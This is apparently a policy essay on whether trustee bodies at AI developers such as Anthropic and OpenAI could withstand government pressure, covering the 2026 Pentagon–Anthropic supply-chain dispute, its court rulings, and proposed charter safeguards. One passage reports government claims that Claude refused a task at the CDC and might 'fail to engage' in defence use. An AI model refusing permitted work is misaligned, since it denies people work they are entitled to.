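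If the directors dismissed him, the staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. Amazon and Google could offer them jobs, as Microsoft did, without needing a vote at Anthropic. Anthropic would also still have its commitments to buy computing power, which thezvi puts at roughly $800 billion. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. If the trustees caused a crisis in those years, investors would need to be much more patient.

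### From private opponents to a state

The opponents who won these disputes were mainly private, but governments took part on both sides. State officials protected the nonprofit's control of OpenAI in 2025. In the Ben & Jerry's dispute, several governments opposed the independent board. More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Seven senators urged Unilever to reverse the boycott, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

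The states' votes had almost nothing to do with the end of the boycott. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. The sales brought bad publicity, but nobody can say how much they mattered, because the activist investor Nelson Peltz was also telling Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott. The pressure fell on Unilever, which had stockholders to placate and assets it could sell. Unilever could act without the independent directors, so they did not have to give in.

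A government that owned all of an AI developer would be in much the same position as Unilever. It could leave the trustees in office while it chose the chief executive, controlled the budget and moved the most valuable assets elsewhere. Unlike Unilever, a national government might also be able to change the laws under which it had to defend itself. Even though Unilever lacked that power, the Ben & Jerry's directors were still in court four years after their first lawsuit.

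The OpenAI case is less useful for predicting how a state would put pressure on trustees. A government would struggle to hire 700 researchers over a weekend, but it could threaten a company in ways that Microsoft could not. None of these disputes involved a government that held a large stake and wanted the trustees to yield. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes closer, although the government was not a stockholder.

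The staff's power to leave could also work against a state. If a government captured the trustees and appointed directors whom the researchers distrusted, the researchers could threaten to quit, which would leave the government with computers and contracts but few people who knew how to use them. But they would need somewhere else to work. In 2023 Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff. Under Altman's and Senator Sanders's proposals, the government would own part of every leading American developer, so researchers who left one to escape the government's influence might find that it also owned part of their next employer.

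## What a government can do without votes

In February 2026, the US government, which owned no shares in Anthropic, used its powers as a customer and a regulator to try to make the company change its policy on military AI. Within about a week, it threatened to compel Anthropic's services, ordered federal agencies to stop using them and declared the company a risk to national security. No stockholder had to approve any of this, and the trust had no formal power to stop it.

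### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

Anthropic was willing to do some military work. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The department accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

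That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

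The department's demand applied to AI suppliers generally. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A good argument for this rule is that Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the politicians who command them, whereas nobody elected Anthropic.

Michael also had a practical worry. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. A defence official would understandably not want to telephone a supplier in the middle of an attack, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as a concession.

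### Three days to agree

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the department needed a company that the first would label a risk.

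Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to stop. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. Within a week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off access to Claude.

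Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had asked for a role in approving operational decisions, and had become hostile in the press. He also complained that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that their terms allowed. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

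Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just described the company as an unacceptable threat, so his email suggests that the designation was at least partly a bargaining tool.

### Two courts and two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures later that month. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department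 of War* reports that they were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

The final rulings came out differently.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
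| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | The judge struck down the designation and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. She also found that it had denied the company the advance notice and hearing required by the Fifth Amendment, and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a "backdoor" into Claude. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department was running it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain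 Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Lin thought the company could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had let it respond before they acted.

The court's judgment did not restore Anthropic's business with the department. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the department may still decline Anthropic's products or lawfully move to another provider, but may not use the Section 3252 designation to do so or forbid its contractors from dealing with Anthropic in unrelated business.

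The Washington court looked at what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. The supply-chain act covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when the department needed it.

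This argument holds even without a backdoor, because a supplier that cannot touch a model after delivery can still decide beforehand what the model will refuse to do. The department could reasonably want to know that its systems would work. The examples of refusals are less persuasive. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

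Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the act concerned hostile or deceptive conduct, and that the majority had let the department threaten any contractor whose restrictions it disliked. Contractor advisers writing in the National Law Review go further and say that, under the majority's reasoning, even a software company that could cut off a customer for not paying might be a supply-chain risk.

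Under the Washington ruling, trustees may give the government a lawful reason to exclude a company from its contracts if they elect directors who insist on training its model to refuse dangerous tasks. This is a problem for trustee bodies because such training is one of the main things a cautious board can ask a company to do.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse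 (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

The government had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal Lin's judgment in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, written after the September ruling, reported no further action in the California case.

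For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. A government with several overlapping statutes can keep acting under one after losing a case under another.

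### The trust's part in the dispute

The trust is not publicly known to have played any part. In Lin's account of the negotiations, Amodei and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, spoke for Anthropic, and no trustee appears. The trustees may have advised them in private but had no need to overrule anyone, because the chief executive was already refusing.

The dispute is therefore weak evidence of what trustees would do if a chief executive wanted to give in. If Amodei had accepted all lawful uses on 27 February, the trustees could have told the directors that this betrayed the mission, but they could not have vetoed the contract. Replacing the directors would have taken far longer than the three days Hegseth allowed, and one of the trust's four seats seems to have been empty at the time.

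The trustees may have affected the outcome earlier, by choosing directors who were prepared to let the company lose a large customer and take the government to court. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the board seriously considered giving in. The founders ran the company and had strong views on both restrictions, which would explain its refusal at least as well.

### An export control and a delayed launch

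In June 2026 the government imposed an export control on Anthropic, an order limiting which foreign countries or people may receive a technology. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to its most advanced models. According to Fortune (2026), the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the control. That Monday, the Defense Department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

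Once again, only the company, not the trustees, could obey the order, negotiate over it or challenge it in court. The trustees might not have wanted to fight it anyway, since they had reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model.

Artvoice reported that the government also held up the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shortly before July. In this case the administration reportedly asked for a delay. A request can be more useful to officials than an order because they don't need a statute that authorises it and don't have to defend it in court. OpenAI was free to refuse, but Altman was then discussing a government stake in the company and had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration.

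The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch but cannot force one. Even if it had judged GPT-5.6 safe, it could not have ordered the company to ignore the administration and release the model.

Both trustee bodies were designed to restrain companies that wanted to move too fast, so they are of little use when a government demands delay. Often that won't matter, because the government may have noticed a real danger. But a government could also hold back one developer while a competitor it preferred went ahead, or keep a powerful model for its own agencies while the public waited. Trustees with a duty to humanity should object to both, but they could do little to stop either.

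### Which tools the trustees can answer

The table sets out what a trustee body can do about each of the main powers that need no shares.

| Government power | Example | Formal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The demand for "all lawful uses" | Trustees can advise the directors, or replace them for accepting bad terms |
| Security designation | Anthropic in March 2026 | None of their own, but the company can sue |
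| Export or access order | Anthropic in June 2026 | None of their own, but the company can sue |
| Request to delay a release | GPT-5.6 | None. OpenAI's committee can order a delay but not a launch |
| Investigation | California's subpoenas to OpenAI | None, and trustees could receive subpoenas too |
| Emergency powers | The threat to use the Defense Production Act | None of their own, but the company can sue |
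| New legislation | Senator Sanders's bill | None, though the company can argue that a law is unconstitutional |

In most of these situations, the trustees' influence depends on the directors' willingness to go to court. That influence has some value, because if Anthropic's directors had been too frightened to sue, the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company might still be in force. Trustees can look for directors who would authorise such a lawsuit.

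However, lawsuits are slow. Anthropic waited less than three weeks for Lin's temporary order but more than five months for her final judgment. It says the Pentagon's blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic could afford to wait, but a smaller developer with the same trust and legal arguments might have run out of money first, or accepted the government's terms to avoid that risk.

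Emergency powers are the hardest to counter because they could compel a company to act as well as punish it for refusing. If the government used the Defense Production Act to demand a model that OpenAI's safety committee had halted, and a court upheld the demand, federal law would override the committee, whatever the foundation's contract with the company said. No court has had to decide whether the act can force a developer to remove restrictions on its model, because Hegseth carried out his other threat.

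New legislation could remove the trustees' powers altogether. An investigation is less drastic, but a director or trustee who expects to spend months answering questions under oath may resign, even if the investigation finds nothing.

### What shares would add

A government that already had all these powers would gain less from a shareholding than an ordinary investor would. It might learn more about the company, since stockholders in a Delaware corporation can ask to inspect certain records for a proper purpose, and a large one can usually get a meeting with management. The Pentagon's first case against Anthropic relied on a mistake about how Claude works. An owner with good technical information might have avoided that mistake, which would have helped the company, but shares alone might not have been enough. The department already had the access it needed to learn the truth, because it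 was a customer and tested each new Claude model with its cloud providers before approving it for use.

Owning shares would also have let the government sue Anthropic's directors for giving up a $200 million agreement and causing other losses. The government's own ban would have caused much of that loss, weakening its case, but Anthropic would still have had to defend the suit while also fighting the designation.

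A financial stake in a developer might restrain a government, because officials who threatened to cripple the company would be threatening the value of public property. The restraint would be weak if the company prospered anyway. The Washington court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since its exclusion. If the government had owned 5%, it would have made billions on paper while blacklisting the company.

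The officials who use these powers are also rarely responsible for the money that could be lost. A defense secretary who wants unrestricted models cares about military performance and would not have to answer for a fall in the value of a Treasury fund.

The law might restrain a government better than money would. Under Delaware law, a stockholder who controls a company owes duties to the other stockholders and may be sued for using that control to harm them. A government with a controlling stake could face such a suit, although it might plead immunity. If it called a company a national security threat while keeping its shares, a judge might doubt its sincerity. Lin gave weight to similar contradictions, including that the government was talking with Anthropic about using Mythos while maintaining that it could not trust the company.

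Some forms of public ownership would weaken a developer's legal defences, however. Anthropic won in California partly because private companies have constitutional rights against the government. A developer that counted as part of the government, as Amtrak does, would find it much harder to claim that the president had violated its freedom of speech.

### Lawful control and capture

A government does not capture a company by enforcing a valid statute against it or by choosing another supplier. The Defense Department was entitled to buy models without restrictions from someone else, as Amodei and Lin both accepted. Hegseth went further by banning contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which punished the company outside the market where the department was a customer. Lin found that no law authorised the ban and called it a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a company's business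 partners intended to hurt the company itself.

Even that was coercion rather than capture, because the government did not gain control of Anthropic or its trust. The company kept both restrictions, and no trustee is known to have left because of the dispute. Hegseth would have been attempting capture if he had offered to lift the designation in return for a new director or a promise from the trustees about how they would use their powers.

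Whether a court upholds the government's action is therefore only part of the test, which must also consider what the government wants in return and whether the law allows it to ask for that. Under the Washington court's reading, officials can designate a supplier that has done nothing hostile. They could use that valid power to seek privately something unrelated to the statute, such as a trustee's resignation. The export control on Anthropic was regulation if officials used it to limit who could receive a powerful model, but it would have become a means of capture if they had offered to withdraw it in exchange for a say in who ran the company.

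Requests are the hardest to classify. An official who learns of a danger may need a launch to wait for a few days, and requiring an act of Congress first would be foolish. But a private request leaves outsiders little to examine. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 while it was discussing a stake for the same administration, and outsiders would struggle to tell a sensible precaution from a favour to a future stockholder.

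## Changes a publicly owned developer would need

A charter can limit the extra power a government gains by owning shares in a developer, although it cannot stop the government from passing laws or cancelling contracts. Many of the rules needed for this already exist in Anthropic's documents or in international advice to governments that own companies.

The main source of that advice is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024). The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and its guidelines are not binding. They warn against both politicians meddling in the business and the state being so passive that managers run the company for themselves. Trustees protect a company from meddling, but they could make passivity worse because they take the choice of most directors away from the owner. The guidelines cover state-owned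 businesses in general, so applying them to an AI developer's trustees is an inference.

### Shares that pay but do not vote

The simplest change is to give the state non-voting stock, like Anthropic's Class N. The state would then receive the same dividends as other investors and could neither pass an override nor block one.

Class N shares generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If a charter copied this rule without carefully defining "unaffiliated", a government could sell its shares to a public pension fund that then voted them as the government wished. The OECD counts several state bodies acting together as one owner, and looks for control through shareholder agreements. A charter could use both tests to decide who counts as the state, but neither would cover a defence contractor that votes with the government because it wants another contract.

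A milder rule would cap the state's votes at a fixed percentage of the total, such as 10%. The charter could adapt the wording of Anthropic's 49.9% limit on Class A votes. Suppose the state owns 30 of 100 shares. The other 70 shares carry 70 votes, so the state can cast about 7.8, which is 10% of the 77.8 total. The state would still have about 7.8 votes if the company issued it more shares, even though it would own more of the company.

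Another idea, from online discussion of Anthropic's trust, is to give each shareholder votes equal to the square root of its shares. If 70 private investors owned 1% each, a state with 30% would cast about 7% of the votes. But the state could regain 30% of the votes by spreading its shares evenly among 30 agencies, so a cap on the agencies' combined votes is safer.

Either a cap or a ban on voting would give the public less say per dollar invested than a hedge fund has. Many voters would find that hard to accept, and a government might refuse to invest on those terms.

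A limit on votes would also achieve little if the state held a golden share with broad vetoes. The OECD accepts golden shares only where they are strictly necessary to protect essential public interests, such as public security, and proportionate to that aim. Under this test, the state could probably hold a veto over selling the company to a hostile foreign buyer, but probably not over pausing a model's training.

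### An override without the state's votes

Excluding the state's votes from an override would prevent the state from removing independent trustees and from keeping its own allies in office, while no voting threshold can prevent both.

The change matters more if the threshold keeps rising, as Morley and colleagues said Anthropic's would. If it reached 95%, a state could block every override with a stake just over the 5% that Sam Altman suggested.

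Even without the state's votes, a few big investors might be able to pass an override. Requiring separate majorities from different groups would make this harder. Anthropic has previously used this method. loops found that its pre-listing charter required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes to convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares. A publicly owned developer could require a supermajority of the stockholders other than the state and, separately, a majority of employees. A government that had frightened investors into supporting it would then still need the support of most employees.

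The same rule has to cover mergers, asset sales and bylaws that would weaken the trustees indirectly. It also has to cover changes to the rule itself and to the limit on the state's votes, or an ordinary majority could repeal them first.

The drawback is that trustees who do their job badly become harder to remove. Jesse Fried, the law professor who prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's, told Gioino that needing the agreement of the trust or its directors can already "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. Each extra group with a veto would slow decisions further. Founders who can choose freely may not want such a structure at all. When Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, neither gave mission guardians a similar role.

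### Two votes, a year apart

Sweden changes its constitution by two parliamentary votes with a general election between them. A developer could likewise require stockholders and employees to approve an override twice, with a fixed interval between the votes. Applying this to trustees is an inference, but the reason is much the same, since a majority that formed in a panic or under a threat would have to last until the second vote.

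OpenAI's directors gave way within five days in 2023, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to change its policy. A one-year interval would outlast most ultimatums and give courts time to rule on any unlawful pressure. Judge Rita Lin took a little over five months to issue such a ruling.

A one-year interval between the two votes would not always include an election. Two years would always include a congressional election, but it would take four to be sure of including a presidential one. Negligent trustees would stay in office for the whole interval, however, and captured trustees could use it to fill the board with their allies. The charter could reduce this danger by requiring any director the trustees elected between the votes to leave if the second vote succeeds.

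### More than one body to choose trustees

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. A publicly owned developer would also need to insulate its trustees from the state, and letting them elect one another, as Anthropic does, would not be enough.

Dividing the appointments among several bodies would make it harder for a state to control a majority of the trustees. In a group of five, the legislature, the employees, a national academy of sciences and a panel of retired judges might each appoint one trustee, and the sitting trustees might elect the fifth. A government would then need to influence at least three of the five choices to control the trust. No published proposal divides the seats exactly this way.

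This protection depends on how independent the appointing bodies are. A national academy that relies on public grants might be easy for the government to persuade. Trustees might also start to act as delegates of whoever chose them, which the OECD says company directors should not do. If a body failed to fill its seat within, say, 90 days, someone else should make the appointment.

Anthropic's trustees serve for one year. The OECD wants the appointment and removal of directors to be independent of election cycles, and suggests limits on their terms and reappointment. Single ten-year terms, with one ending every two years, would meet those aims for trustees. Trustees who could not serve again would have less reason to please anyone, although they might still hope for another job. However, a poorly chosen trustee could stay for a decade.

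An individual trustee should be removable early only if a court finds good cause. The OECD recommends the good-cause standard for directors, and Delaware's Court of Chancery can already remove trustees on similar grounds, but making this the only route would be new. A president might still be able to dismiss a government-appointed trustee, whatever the charter's terms, so it would be wise to keep such trustees in a small minority.

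The charter also needs rules on who can serve. The OECD recommends keeping ministers, heads of regulatory agencies and their deputies off company boards, and making former politicians wait before joining one. A stricter rule that also excluded government advisers would remove some useful candidates. Lichtenberg notes, for example, that Christopher Stubbs, Anthropic's newest trustee, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

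### A public record of requests

Limits on votes and appointments don't stop officials from making informal requests, such as asking for a favour by telephone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a study of control and accountability in frontier AI, proposes that every leading developer publish a governance map and a decision register. It argues that these would give competitors information about a company's governance rather than its technical capabilities.

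The OECD has similar rules for contact between a company and the state that owns it. Under these rules, both should keep accurate records of their communications, and the state should say publicly what kinds of decisions it can give instructions about. Companies should also be able to report officials who overstep their role.

A publicly owned developer could record every request from an official about a trustee, a director or the release of a model, and publish it after a set delay. A request to hold back a model for a week because of a newly discovered danger would look reasonable, but an official would find it much harder to explain a request to drop a candidate for the trust.

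The company should also publish the rules themselves. loops wants Anthropic to release its trust agreement and the voting agreement that seems to bind the trust. loops found no clause in the charter then in force that let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that the power must be in the trust agreement. Outsiders need to read an override clause to judge how well it would resist a state.

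Officials could respond to a public record by putting less in writing, and some requests would concern military secrets. According to *Who Can Say No?*, permanent damage is most likely to come from defence and intelligence systems, whose records are also the least likely to be public. The published entries might therefore contain the least information about the systems where they mattered most. The OECD suggests closed meetings for confidential matters in legislative hearings, and a committee of legislators could review secret entries that way.

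### Letting outsiders go to court

At Anthropic, only the company and groups of long-term stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. If a state captured the trustees, they would choose most of the company's directors, and the state might also be the largest long-term stockholder, so many of those entitled to enforce the agreement would not want to.

The OECD recommends that outsiders, including competitors, have access to an unbiased court or arbitrator when they believe someone has violated their rights. Letting outsiders enforce a company's public purpose would go further. The terms of a Delaware purpose trust can already appoint an enforcer, so a trust agreement could give that role to a university or a charity, or allow any hundred employees to sue together.

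If outsiders could sue, a competitor might do so to slow the company down, or a government might fund a lawsuit against trustees it disliked. The agreement could reduce that risk by denying outsiders damages and letting them challenge only breaches of procedure, such as an improper appointment or a hidden conflict of interest. The company's directors would still decide whether a model is safe enough to release. However, outsiders would be unable to sue trustees who followed every procedure but neglected the mission.

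### A state with 30% of the votes

Suppose a listed developer has seven directors. Five trustees elect four of them, and the stockholders elect the other three. A state owns 30% of the voting shares, and the company has no founders' share like Anthropic's.

Under the plain design, an override needs 85% of all outstanding votes and covers only direct changes to the trustees' powers or membership. The trustees elect one another every year, and Delaware's default rules apply to everything else.

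The revised design works as follows:

- In ordinary votes, the state casts no more than 10% of the total.
- An override needs 75% of the votes cast by the other stockholders, at least two-thirds of whose shares must vote, and a majority of employees.
- The stockholders and employees must approve it twice, a year apart.
- The same procedure applies to any merger, asset sale or charter change that would weaken the trustees.
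- Five bodies appoint the trustees for ten years, and existing stockholders have the first right to buy new shares.

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has published this combination as a proposal.

| What the state attempts | Plain 85% override | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the trustees by a vote | Fails if holders of 15% or more object or stay away | Fails unless other stockholders and employees agree twice |
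| Getting allies appointed as trustees | Can succeed, and the state can then block their removal | Can succeed slowly, but others can reverse it |
| Amending the trustees' powers | Same as removing them by a vote | Same as removing them by a vote |
| Amending the charter around them | Can succeed with four directors and a bare majority of votes | Fails unless other stockholders and employees agree twice |
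| Diluting other holders | Can succeed with four directors | Can gain the state more shares but no more than 10% of the vote |

To remove the trustees under the plain design, the state needs another 55 votes from the 70 it does not own, or nearly 79% of them. If only three-quarters of those 70 vote, the override fails even when every voter supports it. (The table says 15% "or more" would do for simplicity; holders of exactly 15% could not quite stop it.)

 

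The state would do better to try to influence the trustees' annual elections. Once three of the five trustees were its allies, its 30% of the vote would protect them, because the other stockholders hold only 70% and would need 85% to act against them.

Under the revised rules, the state would have to influence three separate appointments, and its shares could not keep the new trustees in office. If the employees agreed, other stockholders could remove the trustees with 52.5 of their 70 votes at full turnout, or with as few as 35 at the lowest permitted turnout. The lower threshold is also a weakness, because contractors and investors who depended on the government might supply 35 votes against independent trustees, although they would have to do so twice and win over the employees.

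Under the plain design, it is easier for the state to amend the charter to get around the trustees. It might propose adding two board seats for stockholders to fill, or removing the company's public benefit purpose. Either amendment would need the board's approval and just over 20 votes beyond the state's own, about 29% of those it does not own. The state could also try to elect its candidates to the three board seats that stockholders fill. If 70% of the other shares voted, it would need about a fifth of those votes. With those three directors, the support of one director chosen by the trustees could give it a majority of the board.

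The revised rules would require the double vote, in which the state has no part, for both amendments. On an amendment that did not affect the trustees, the state could still vote up to its cap, but it would need the support of about 44% of the other shares instead of 29%.

The state could dilute other stockholders without an override. Before Anthropic's listing, its board could issue authorised stock by a simple majority, according to loops, although some kinds of issue triggered protections against dilution. In the plain design, four directors friendly to the state could sell it 40 new shares for every 100 existing ones, raising its holding from 30% to 50%. Stock exchange rules might require a stockholder vote on such a large sale, but the state could vote in it.

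The OECD recommends considering pre-emptive rights, which let existing holders buy new shares first, in proportion to their holdings. At a company worth $1 trillion, the 40 new shares would cost $400 billion, and the other holders would have to pay $280 billion of that to avoid dilution. Many could not afford to, so the state would probably still increase its share of the profits, but the cap would stop it from also gaining votes. Pre-emptive rights would also slow down a company that needed to raise money quickly, as AI developers often do.

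### The democratic objection

If citizens own 30% of a company, or half of it as Senator Sanders proposes, their elected government could reasonably expect to have a say in running it. But under the revised rules, unelected trustees would choose most of the directors of a public asset, and courts would protect the trustees' jobs.

The OECD guidelines support much of this objection. They treat a dominant state shareholder's power over decisions such as the board's composition as a legitimate right of ownership. They also say that protections for minority shareholders should not prevent a majority state owner from exercising legitimate influence, and that whoever manages the state's shares should answer to a body such as the legislature. If the state owned more than half the company, excluding its votes would be hard to reconcile with these principles.

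One reply is that the trustees' mandate can be narrow. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's trustees do not personally approve what Claude refuses to do or how its content filters work. Legislators can still regulate the company or ban a product. The OECD itself asks governments to state their expectations and then stay out of management. But this reply is weaker for AI than for a railway, because the directors of a leading developer may have to decide questions that no legislature has considered, and the people who choose those directors influence the answers.

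Fixed terms would prevent any group of trustees from holding power indefinitely, but they would give voters little influence because the legislature in the example would fill its one seat only once every ten years.

Cumulative voting, which the OECD mentions as a way to protect minority stockholders, could give the public a more regular voice. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its holder can give them all to one candidate. With three seats, anyone with more than a quarter of the votes can be sure of electing one director, but needs more than half to be sure of two. A state with 30% could therefore choose one director openly, and the other stockholders could still choose two. The charter would have to lift the 10% cap for these elections.

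Another argument for limiting the government's power is that doing so would protect democracy. *Who Can Say No?* describes frontier AI as having no single centre of control. A president who controlled a leading developer's board, regulated its competitors and directed the armed forces that bought its products would come much closer to being such a centre. A government might then use the company's AI against its critics or to gain an unfair advantage in the next election. The OECD generally favours putting a state's shareholdings under one body, but warns that concentrating so much corporate power is risky where the rule of law is weak.

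The charter could also let elected legislators end the trustees' protection. For example, it could restore the state's full votes if two-thirds of each house of Congress approved, then approved again after the next election. This would keep a president from doing it alone or a temporary majority from doing it quickly. This procedure is an inference from the case for delayed votes.

But Congress cannot bind its successors to such a procedure. A later Congress could pass an ordinary law that gave the state's shares full votes or abolished the trustees, and the company could only argue that the law was unconstitutional. The trustees would therefore be protected from a president acting through the government's shares, but much less from one with a majority in Congress.
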